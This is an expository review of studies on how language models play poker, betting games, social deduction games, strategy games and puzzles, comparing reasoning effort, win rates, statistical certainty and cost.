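Long reasoning helps only if the chosen action follows from it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined both the play and the written reasoning of models in two simpler kinds of poker. Leduc hold'em uses a six-card deck, and limit Texas hold'em has fixed bet sizes. Eight models played against four conventional game-playing programs in each game.

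The reasoning model o4-mini did not stand out. In Leduc it lost an average of 2.6 chips over 100 games, while GPT-4.1 mini won 14.0 and GPT-4o won 9.0. In limit hold'em it lost 42.2, while GPT-4.1 mini lost 46.7 and GPT-4o lost 71.2. These samples are too small to rank the models, because a single game of limit hold'em can be worth up to 99 chips, and o4-mini's results ranged from a gain of 111 against one program to a loss of 117 against another. Results were more consistent against the program built to approximate a Nash equilibrium, which beat all eight models in both games.

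Dai and colleagues describe three faults in the models' written reasoning. The models relied on rules of thumb. They also got facts wrong, as when GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold it, although the hand would win about 60% of the time. And they sometimes acted against their own conclusions, which the researchers call a "knowing-doing gap". The small model Qwen2.5-3B, for example, correctly reasoned that a ten and a three was a weak hand it should fold, but then raised.

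GPT-4.1 mini graded 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.80 for using poker theory instead of rules of thumb, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.98. They scored 1.85 and 1.87 for acting in line with their stated reasoning. So o4-mini reasoned more like an expert, but its actions matched its reasoning no better and it did not win more chips. The samples are small, and GPT-4.1 mini was also grading itself. Training one model on expert-style reasoning likewise improved its explanations more than its play.

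### Newly invented betting games

Models' training data includes a lot about poker, so their poker results may partly reflect memory. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a program to generate new two-player betting games. The program combines deals, betting rounds, auctions, secret roles and chances to look at the opponent's cards. Twelve models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 matches of one deal each. Opponents played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from the better cards.

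GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, followed by GPT-5.4 (+0.64) and then Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63). These four models' margins of error overlap. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model from 2024, came last at −2.56, two chips behind the next weakest. Shadarevian and colleagues do not group the models by reasoning, and Llama is the oldest of the twelve, so its deficit does not measure how much reasoning helps.

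In a smaller experiment, four models played the same deals against the same opponents at low and at high reasoning effort. All four did better at high effort, by 0.06 chips per game (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.19 (GPT-5.4), 0.37 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.53 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it is based on just 30 pairs of matches in three games. More reasoning probably helps in these games, but by much less than the gap between strong and weak models.

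A model's rank in one game does not reliably predict its rank in another. After correcting for noise, the variance from some models doing better or worse at particular games was about a third of the variance between the models' overall strengths. Without Llama it was about two thirds, though with a wide margin of error. In a further set of six games, Claude Fable 5.1 came first among ten models in a board game with hidden areas and third in a market game, but between sixth and eighth in three card games. On the eight hardest of the 50 games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 to 5.6 chips per game, partly because the stakes were higher.

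Shadarevian and colleagues could compute the equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that gave up no expected value in 99.1% of the decisions they could score. But it did not randomise as the equilibrium does. When they gave it the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium mixes actions, it changed its answer in only 9% of those situations. An opponent who knew of this habit could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal in games this small. The larger games, where models differ most, were too big to solve.

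One of the games closely resembles the example of Alice and Bob. It has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both correctly worked out the equilibrium in their reasoning. Astra then bluffed against Llama, mistakenly assuming that Llama would play well. Llama called every time with the queen, and Astra lost six chips per bluff.

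Another experiment suggests how much such assumptions matter. Shadarevian and colleagues tested models against programmed opponents in five solved games and scored each model's play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. When the prompt described the opponent's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1. Without the description, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Llama scored 0.53 either way. The stronger models could calculate an almost perfect reply to a strategy they were told, but when they weren't told it, a single deal gave them little chance to discover it.

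### Predicting another player's reasoning

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how far models think ahead about other players. They had 22 models play 13 games in which each player makes one choice, and repeated each game 30 times. Some games were purely competitive, while others rewarded cooperation or hid part of the other player's situation.

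Their measure assumes that players reason at different levels. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and higher levels respond to a mixture of those below. Players also make errors, choosing an action with probability proportional to

exp(λ × expected payoff)

where λ grows with the level. Jia and colleagues then found the average level that best explained each model's choices in each game.

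The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led overall. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, gives scores for each game, so the matched pair R1 and DeepSeek-V3 can be compared. R1 scored higher in 10 of the 13 games, and its average level was 2.5, compared with 0.9 for V3. Its advantage came mostly from the cooperative games, the games that mix cooperation with conflict, and two games with hidden information.

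In the three competitive games, which are the closest to strategy games, R1 averaged 0.5, V3 0.2, GPT-4o 1.4 and o1 4.1. Low scores in such games may not indicate weak reasoning, because the measure treats random choice as the absence of reasoning. Where the equilibrium is to choose at random with equal probabilities, a perfect player would be scored at level 0.

Asking general-purpose models to reason step by step had mixed effects here too. It raised V3's score from 0.2 to 3.3 in one cooperative game but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.1 in a game about interpreting another player's signals. Jia and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve decisions.

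### Bluffing in conversation

Poker players bluff by betting, while players in social deduction games have to lie in words and keep the lie consistent with what others will learn later. Blood on the Clocktower divides its players into a good team and a smaller evil team whose members know one another. Each day the players vote to execute someone, and each night the evil team's leader, the Demon, kills a player. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

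Patel (November 2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games, each between a good team of copies of one model and an evil team of copies of another. The best player, GPT-6 Astra (released in September), was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February), which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them.

In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would still work after he died, suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and one of them later used an ability to confirm that he had been evil. This made the Demon's false claim look true, and the good players believed it until the evil team won. The plan depended on predicting what evidence the good team would find and what they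 would conclude from it, so deduction was useful in a way that it isn't for choosing how often to bluff with a jack.

Patel's results show rapid improvement within 2026, but they do not show how much of it comes from reasoning, because Patel did not compare models with reasoning on and off.

### How many games are enough

Saba Imran had six models play Coup, a card game in which players claim to hold particular characters and lose a card if someone catches them lying. Imran concluded that reasoning models usually do better, although Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to beat GPT-5 mini when the players could not talk. The study has only 53 games. With six players, a model of average strength should win one game in six, but luck alone could easily produce a win rate anywhere from 7% to 27%. Splitting the games by whether players could talk makes that range wider. It would take about 480 games to show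 that a model that wins 20% of the time is better than average. Imran also suspects that Coup is too easy for these models, so that many of the results depend on luck.

Two players must play roughly 1/d² games before the expected gap between them exceeds what luck would usually produce, where d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. That is about 100 games for a win rate of 60% and about 400 for 55%. A study needs roughly twice as many to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A gap as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 should be detectable within a dozen games.

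Poker takes more play to tell models apart because the sums at stake vary so much. Based on the standard errors that Provost and colleagues report, the gap between GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning would have been larger than luck would likely explain after about 750 hands each. Over 5,000 hands, differences of less than about 10 big blinds per 100 hands could still be luck, even among the most precisely measured models. Telling GPT-5.3 at high effort from the same model at extra-high effort would take about 100,000 hands each with AIVAT, and about a million without it.

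## Changing the reasoning effort, the time limit and the cost

Raising a model's reasoning effort has improved its play in chess, poker, tic-tac-toe and several newly invented games when it had no time limit. In tic-tac-toe tests at three effort levels, the first increase produced most of the improvement, and the second used far more tokens. Long reasoning can be a disadvantage in games that continue while the model is thinking.

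### What a change of effort controls

Comparing one model with itself at different effort levels rules out differences in age, size and training data as explanations. GPT-5.4's much smaller poker losses at extra-high effort are therefore stronger evidence that reasoning helps than a gap between two separate models.

Models still differ widely in how much they reason at the same effort level. In the tic-tac-toe test by Rada and Lisý, GPT-5 nano wrote 1,055 tokens per move at low effort, more than GPT-5 mini wrote at medium effort. Readers can therefore infer little about other models from a result at "low" or "high" effort unless the researchers also report how much each model wrote.

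The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. The poker prompt allowed only a sentence or two of explanation, so the test compared long reasoning with almost none. The test overstates the advantage over general-purpose models if a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off plays worse than they do.

Higher effort also costs more. For the same money, a low-effort model could answer several times per move and play the most common answer. Picking the best answer would be harder, because in direct play it may not be clear how good a move was until the game ends.

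### Low, medium and high effort

The table shows how often two small models chose a best move in tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming that errors are independent.

| Model | Effort | Best moves | Tokens per move | Chance of four best moves in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | low | 73.1% | 1,055 | 29% |
| GPT-5 nano | medium | 84.3% | 3,527 | 51% |
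| GPT-5 nano | high | 88.0% | 7,248 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | low | 75.8% | 351 | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium | 88.7% | 763 | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | high | 92.2% | 1,899 | 72% |

At medium effort, GPT-5 mini used about 400 more tokens per move than at low effort and made fewer than half as many errors. At high effort, it used another 1,100 tokens per move and made about a third fewer errors than at medium effort. This second gain could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals at medium and high effort overlap for both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A better model can also substitute for longer reasoning. GPT-5 mini at medium effort matched GPT-5 nano at high effort with about a tenth of the tokens.

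*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the tree of moves and replies that each model considered in its written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B considered larger trees at high effort than at medium effort and won more of its games. The researchers call this causal evidence that search improves play. The result shows that higher effort improved play, but the larger trees may not be the only reason, because higher effort may also have led the model to check the position more carefully.

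Shadarevian and colleagues tested four models at two effort levels on newly invented betting games, and all four did better at the higher level. If effort made no difference, this would happen one time in 16. The test covered 260 pairs of matches in total, and the estimates for individual models are imprecise. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 32 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.83 chips per game to a gain of 2.00, so the test could have missed a large effect. For GPT-5.4, with 94 pairs, the interval runs from 0.00 to a gain of 0.36. GPT-5.4's estimated gain of 0.19 chips per game equals its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tournament.

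A hobby project, MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026), suggests the same for Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which many cards change the rules. The model being tested uses software tools to draw cards and return them to the deck, and must keep track of everything else itself. No program enforces the rules, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort judges afterwards whether each turn was legal and scores it.

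| Model | Score, low effort | Score, medium effort | Cost per attempted turn, low | Cost per attempted turn, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 95.4 | $0.06 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0 | 90.3 | $0.24 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.6 | 39.8 | $0.18 | $0.19 |

The score charts don't show the number of games or a margin of error, so the size of these gains is uncertain. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 nano outscored the larger GPT-5.4 mini 68.2 to 60.1, which suggests that gaps of several points can be noise. GPT-5.5 also graded its own play. Because the models had to apply the rules unaided, a higher score may reflect applying them correctly more than better strategy.

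### Games that do not wait for an answer

In a timed game, reasoning uses up the player's time as well as money. GPT-5.3 at extra-high effort took more than five minutes per poker hand on average, which would be too slow for a fast game. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with STAR, a two-player war game on a grid of 15 by 15 hexagons. Both sides start with the same units, and enemy units are hidden unless they are in view. Forests and hills slow movement but help the defender.

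The turn-based version sets no limit on how long a model can reason, but in the real-time version a model that answers slowly misses chances to act. The table shows the share of games won by two matched pairs and two other models.

| Model | Turn-based | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 23% | 73% |
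| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 54% | 17% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

The "Thinking" versions are reasoning models and the "Instruct" versions are general-purpose ones. In both pairs, the reasoning model did better than the general-purpose one in the turn-based contest, which had no clock, but worse in the real-time contest. The turn-based contest had 14 models and the real-time one had 18, so comparisons within each pair are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

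Slow reasoning is the most likely cause of the reversal for Qwen3-30B. The Instruct version took 492 actions per game and the Thinking version only 95. A smaller share of the Thinking version's commands failed, 18.9% compared with 30.9%. But if those rates apply to all the actions counted, it still carried out only about 77 valid actions per game, compared with about 340 for the Instruct version. Qwen3-32B, which also reasons before acting, took 43 actions per game in total.

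Long reasoning explains less of Kimi K2's losses in real-time games. The Instruct version did not reason at length but still won only about a third of its games, so something else also held both versions back. Speed also depends partly on the company that runs the model, and Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's strong real-time results partly to fast hosting. A reasoning model that lost these games might win them on faster hardware.

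The turn-based results rest on few games. Many of the win rates are thirteenths, such as 7/13 and 3/13, which suggests that each model played each of its 13 opponents about once. The gap between Kimi K2's 100% and 14% is too large to be luck, but the gap between Qwen3-30B's 50% and 23% could be. Luck could also explain the result of the contest's only test of the same model with reasoning on and off, in which Qwen3-8B won 30% of its games with reasoning and 8% without. DeepSeek's chat version came third with 81%, so reasoning was not essential for a high place.

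In the turn-based games, the extra time can also help a model plan its attacks. Kimi K2 Thinking had three units attack one valuable enemy unit together and ignored closer but less dangerous targets. Weaker models mostly followed simple greedy rules.

Many rankings do not account for speed. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game played entirely in text, the time a model takes to answer has no effect on the result. Nine models from across its ranking, including the top and bottom, did almost equally well on a 200-question quiz about the state of the game, so the differences in rank came mainly from their decisions. Such a ranking cannot be used to predict which model would win if the game continued while the models were thinking.

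### Playing strength and price across current models

The broadest comparison of strength and cost comes from Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Google-owned Kaggle run contests between language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 games between 39 models up to 11 November 2026. Five of the ten games are board games with no hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, bargaining, a team word game, a team coin-collecting game, and Dark Hex, in which players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones.

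Playing every pair equally often would waste money on one-sided matches. The scheduler therefore estimates the models' ratings as results come in and calculates its confidence *q* that it has each pair in the right order. In most games, a pair starts with a target of 20 games in each seating order. Once *q* exceeds 0.95, the target falls to

20 × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

rounded down. At 98% confidence the target is 15 games, and at 99% it is nine. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again. This rule cut the number of games by 62% and the bill from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. The team also replayed an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had met 40 times. With about a quarter of the games, the scheduler put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order and always found the same top five.

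The overall rating gives each of the ten games equal weight. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). GPT-6 Luna is last with 78. The top three have not played the poker contest. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means it is expected to score 59% against Argon.

To compare costs, Plomecka and colleagues divide each model's cost per turn in a game by the average for that game. They then take the geometric mean of the ten ratios, so that one expensive game does not dominate, and convert the result back to cents. For six of the 39 models, no other model is both cheaper and stronger. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, compare each model with the one above it.

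| Model | Rating | Cost per turn | Points gained per extra cent | Points gained per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 0.13¢ | | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 0.23¢ | about 410 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 211 | 1.04¢ | 113 | 42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 2.40¢ | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 7.24¢ | 17 | 52 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 27.74¢ | 3 | 33 |

Dividing each rating by its cost would be misleading, because only differences between ratings are meaningful. An extra cent adds over 100 times as many points at the bottom of the table as at the top. Before the last step, each doubling of cost adds roughly 40 to 55 points, which gives an expected score of about 56% to 58% against the cheaper model.

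These figures compare different models, and Plomecka and colleagues do not report the models' effort settings, so the figures do not show how much increasing one model's effort would raise its rating. Ratings also depend on the harness. When the team reran eight of the models with updated software, their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, gains as large as those associated with up to two doublings of cost. The ratings of the models that the team did not rerun changed by at most 27 points.

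### When a cheaper model that reasons less is enough

In chess, GPT-6 Astra is rated 1,437 and costs 30.67 cents per turn, while Gemini 3.7 Flash is rated 1,399 and costs 1.19 cents. The rating difference gives Astra an expected score of only 55% against Flash, and the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap. Each player takes about 42 turns per game, so Astra costs about $12.90 per game and Flash about 50 cents. Flash uses about half as many tokens per turn, but most of the saving comes from its lower price per token. Flash is the better choice for someone who needs a chess player for hundreds of games.

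In Lines of Action, however, where players try to connect all their pieces into one group, Astra is the better choice even though it costs 11 times as much per turn as Flash. It leads Flash by 663 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of 98%, so Flash would lose nearly every game. Their overall ratings, 313 and 222, don't show how much the gap depends on the game.

The models that use the most tokens don't necessarily play chess best. The 19 strongest models used a median of about 6,100 tokens per turn, and the other 20 used a median of about 7,300. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, used 19,572 and is rated 441 points below Gemini 4 Argon, which used 2,993. These counts appear to include the prompt. Newer models often play better with less reasoning, so replacing an old model can both improve play and reduce the cost.

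The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had its most striking failure in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines between dots and score the squares they complete. It came last of 39 models, although it used 46,326 tokens per turn, more than twice as many as any other. It may have played badly, or it may have run out of time or tokens before giving a move.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equal overall in the first set of results, but their records in individual games suggest that reasoning matters most where a model uses more of it. Opus wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in four of the board games, and won 54 of their 68 games there. Sol wrote about twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining. It won 118 of 200 poker matches, and eight bargaining games to Opus's two, with 12 draws. But Opus lost all eight chess games despite writing slightly more tokens than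 Sol, and won only as many coin games as it lost despite writing three times as many. The models also differ in other ways, so these results cannot show that the extra reasoning caused the wins.

Lowering the effort does not always save money. Across four sets of agent tasks outside games, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found no reliable savings from switching reasoning off, because the models took more steps and had to process their growing history again at each one. The same could happen in a game whose harness lets the model request the board or the legal moves before it acts. Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they solved at lower effort. The best way to choose a setting for a particular game is to play a few dozen games at each level and compare the results and costs.

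## The same puzzles played directly and by written programs

Reasoning models usually have a smaller lead over general-purpose models when they write programs to play puzzles than when they play the puzzles directly. The main evidence is PUZZLEPLEX, in which Long and colleagues tested eleven models from late 2024 and early 2025 on both tasks. In direct play, the five reasoning models took the top five places with scores from 0.49 to 0.62, and the best general-purpose model scored 0.43. In the programming task, the general-purpose GPT-4.1 scored 0.51, close to o4-mini at 0.53 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.52. But many of the programs never worked, and in one of the study's comparisons the lead was no smaller in programming than in direct play.

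### The puzzles and the hand-made players

Thirteen of the 15 puzzles use only text, and the other two are versions of text puzzles with images. Long and colleagues adapted some of the puzzles from a magazine column and devised the rest. They chose puzzles with no publicly available strategies that a model could have memorised.

In CardNim, one of the two-player games, each player holds number cards and uses up one per turn to remove that many stones from a shared pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins, and a player who cannot use any card loses. Suppose five stones are left and both players hold 1, 2 and 3. If the first player removes 2 or 3, the opponent takes the rest and wins. If the first player removes 1, the opponent removes 3, leaving one stone that the first player cannot take with only 2 and 3 in hand. The first player therefore loses whatever they do. A short program can find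 this by checking every sequence of cards.

The one-player puzzles include OptimalTouring, in which the player plans a day's route between tourist sites with different values and opening hours. Five of the 13 text puzzles involve chance. Long and colleagues left these five out of direct play because reliable results would have taken too many expensive runs.

They also wrote a conventional program for each puzzle as a comparison. Some search exhaustively, and others take whatever looks best at each step. At the easy level, four of the five opponents in the two-player games without chance move at random.

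All scores run from 0 to 1. In two-player games, the score is the win rate, with a draw counted as half a win. In one-player puzzles, it is either the share of puzzles solved or a comparison with the best result any player achieved. In direct play, the prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning, so the general-purpose models also did some reasoning in writing. A model had five attempts to state a move in the right format, but an illegal move ended the game.

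### The lead on comparable puzzles

The headline scores for the two tasks cover different puzzles, so the table includes only puzzles that don't involve chance. Each figure is the average of four published scores, for one-player and two-player puzzles at the easy and normal levels.

| Player | Type | Direct play | Average program | Best of 32 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
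| o4-mini | reasoning | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Grok 3 mini | reasoning | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general-purpose | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general-purpose | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
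| Gemma 3 27B | general-purpose | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | general-purpose | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

o4-mini leads GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same week, by 0.15 in direct play but by 0.04 when the models write programs. R1's lead over V3, which shares its base model, falls from 0.21 to 0.14. QwQ-32B beat every general-purpose model in direct play, but its programs scored lower on average than those of every general-purpose model except Phi-4.

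Win rates depend on the opponents, so a model's score can rise just because the other models' programs break more often. The rise in Llama's score from 0.22 to 0.35 therefore does not mean that its programs play better than it does when it plays directly.

The hand-made players are a more consistent baseline because they stay the same in both tasks. Long and colleagues report each model's win rate against them in direct play and how far that rate drops when the model writes a program to play instead. The last two rows of the next table come from those figures.

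| Comparison | Lead in direct play | Lead with programs |
|---|---|---|
| R1 over V3, one-player puzzles | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| R1 over V3, two-player games | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| o4-mini over GPT-4.1, one-player puzzles | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| o4-mini over GPT-4.1, two-player games | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| R1 over V3, against hand-made players only | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini over GPT-4.1, against hand-made players only | 0.17 | 0.23 |

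R1's lead shrinks only in one-player puzzles, while almost all of the drop in o4-mini's lead occurs in two-player games. Against the hand-made players, R1's lead hardly changes and o4-mini's grows. So the lead doesn't shrink consistently, even within this study.

### Broken programs and weak strategies

Long and colleagues recorded how each run ended. The table gives the results for five models in the programming task.

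| Model | Ended normally | Did not meet the required format | Syntax error | Crashed while running | Broke a rule or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61% | 26% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 18% | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 18% | 16% | 11% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 61% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 7% | 54% | 19% | 1% |

QwQ-32B's low score therefore comes mostly from writing invalid Python. Long and colleagues ran the programs without the repairs that ProxyWar allows. A repair step would probably have fixed many of these programs, since a syntax error is usually easy to correct once reported.

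Similarly, some of R1's lead may come from V3's failures rather than from better strategy. Dividing each score by the share of runs that ended normally doesn't correct for this. It would raise V3's overall programming score from 0.40 to 1.5 on a scale that ends at 1, probably because a program can also win when its opponent's program fails first.

The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 separates the two causes better, because their programs worked about equally often. GPT-4.1's programs won 50.2% of their decisive games against o4-mini's, up from 28.6% in direct play. But against the normal-level hand-made players, o4-mini's programs won about 35% of their games and GPT-4.1's about 9%. Failures to run can hardly explain a gap that large. The most likely explanation is that almost any working program does well in a group where many programs are broken, while a weak strategy loses to a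 competent opponent.

Rule-breaking also accounts for some of the reasoning models' lead in direct play. GPT-4.1 broke a rule in 32% of its runs and o4-mini in 19%. These rates overstate the problem, because two of the games normally end when a player makes an illegal move. One of them is SudoKill, in which players take turns filling in a Sudoku grid and the first to break its rules loses. When Long and colleagues listed the legal moves in the SudoKill prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.30 to 0.60 on the easy level and from 0.10 to 0.70 on the normal level. o4-mini's score rose only from 0.40 to 0.50 and from 0.20 to 0.40, which put it behind GPT-4.1. The scores are all multiples of a tenth, which suggests about ten games each, so the new order could be luck. Still, GPT-4.1's improvement suggests that it did badly at this game largely because it had trouble finding legal moves.

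Scores on another puzzle, TidyTower, depended more on the prompt than on the model. The player rotates coloured cubes in a stack until all the front faces match. Both models scored zero with the standard prompt, as did nearly all the others. When Long and colleagues removed earlier messages from the prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 100% of the easy puzzles and 90% of the normal ones, and o4-mini solved them all.

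### Choosing the best of 32 programs

Testing all 32 programs and keeping the strongest makes up for many failures. If each V3 program has a 26% chance of working and failures are independent, a single program will probably fail, but at least one of 32 will almost certainly work. Failures may cluster in particular puzzles, which would lower the chance that at least one works.

Picking the best program should therefore remove most of the effect of formatting errors. Yet among the best programs, R1's lead over V3 stays at 0.14 and o4-mini's lead over GPT-4.1 stays at 0.04. This suggests that R1 also writes better strategies than V3, although there were fewer working V3 programs to choose from.

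A user who can test programs gains more from generating several and keeping the best than from choosing between o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's best program scores 0.62 on average, compared with 0.51 for a typical o4-mini program. Gemini 2.5 Pro gains the most from selection, and its best programs score 0.77, about the same as the hand-made players.

To find the best program, the user needs working code for the puzzle, a way to score the results, enough games to tell skill from luck and, in a two-player game, suitable opponents. If 32 programs each have a true win rate of 50% and play ten games, the luckiest will win about eight on average. The user can correct for this by choosing the program on one set of games and measuring it on another. Long and colleagues used a fixed set of starting positions, so their best-of-32 scores probably include some luck.

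### Tokens and cost

In direct play, R1 generated an average of 9,421 tokens and V3 2,013. In the programming task, R1's average rose to 11,977 and V3's fell to 1,134, so the ratio between them grew from about five to more than ten. The ratio between OpenAI's two models shrank. In direct play, o4-mini averaged 4,509 tokens and GPT-4.1 1,588, but in the programming task they averaged 1,870 and 1,287. o4-mini therefore did little extra reasoning when it wrote programs, which may help explain why its lead over GPT-4.1 nearly disappeared in the overall scores. This does not explain its larger lead against the hand-made players.

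Long and colleagues also plotted score against tokens for R1 and V3 in direct play on the one-player puzzles. R1's score generally rose as it wrote more, while V3's stayed flat or fell. R1 also wrote more on normal puzzles than on easy ones, while V3 wrote about the same amount on both. The curves suggest R1 makes better use of long answers, but they do not prove the extra text caused the higher scores, because answer length was not fixed in advance. The curves also cover only three puzzles, and both models scored zero on one of them, TidyTower.

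Writing programs cost much less than playing directly. For the seven models that Long and colleagues paid to use online, direct play cost $903 and the programming task cost $65, even though the programming task covered more puzzles and included 32 programs for each. All of o4-mini's programs together cost $3.27, compared with $90.03 for its direct play.

### How certain the difference is

The reasoning models' lead in direct play is much better established than the overlapping 95% confidence intervals suggest (0.62 ± 0.15 for R1 and 0.43 ± 0.10 for V3). The models faced the same puzzles, so comparing them puzzle by puzzle is more informative. Averaged over both levels, R1 scored higher than V3 on seven of the eight puzzles and tied on TidyTower, and o4-mini did the same against GPT-4.1. If two models were equally good, one of them would win all seven untied puzzles only about once in 64 cases.

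The drop in o4-mini's lead between the tasks, from 0.15 to 0.04, is less certain. Long and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor scores for individual puzzles in the programming task, so the same check can't be done there. With only eight puzzles, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the drop.

The models are also old. Reasoning still helps a newer model in direct play. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test on logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 improved 81-fold across its reasoning effort levels. When writing programs, newer models probably make fewer syntax and formatting errors than QwQ-32B and V3 did. This could either narrow the reasoning model's lead with programs or reveal differences in strategy that broken code had hidden.

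### Other studies of both tasks

A smaller study found the opposite pattern, in which reasoning models had a larger lead when they wrote programs. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang tested R1, V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, the last both with and without reasoning, on four puzzles in six sizes. In one of them, Blocks World, the player moves stacked blocks one at a time into a target order. R1 solved nine of 30 puzzles when answering directly, and V3 solved seven. When writing programs, R1 succeeded in all five attempts at every size and V3 in one of five. Qwen 3 succeeded in five of five with reasoning and two of five without.

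The results were different for the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. No model solved it directly with nine or more disks, but all four wrote programs that solved it every time, even with 13. The solution is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so the models had probably seen it many times. Reasoning may matter more when a model has to devise an algorithm than when it can recall one.

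Each of these results comes from only five attempts, and the prompt did not ask the models to reason before writing code, which probably put the general-purpose models at a disadvantage. R1's programs also did much better than V3's in River Crossing, but those results deserve less weight because *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which introduced this set of puzzles, had to answer an objection to the versions with more than six pairs of travellers.

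General-purpose models can also catch up if they are allowed to run code while answering. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let four of them run code, gave them two worked examples per task, and compared them with reasoning models that had no code. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, V3's score rose from 22.1% to 71.6%, compared with 84.2% for R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 36.8% to 98.9% and overtook its reasoning counterpart, which scored 87.4%. V3 needed the worked examples and scored only 12.6% with code alone. Because the reasoning models could not run code, the test does not show which type of model uses code better.

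Later studies show that programs can match or beat direct play, but they do not compare reasoning and general-purpose models as programmers. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested direct play and written programs on 16 one-player text games. Playing directly, GPT-5.2 earned an average reward of 0.635 without reasoning and 0.844 at high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 0.673 playing directly, while programs it wrote earned 0.870. It needed an average of 89 rounds of testing and revision per game, guided by the rewards its programs earned. Despite their higher average, the programs beat GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort in only three games, lost to it in five and tied in eight.

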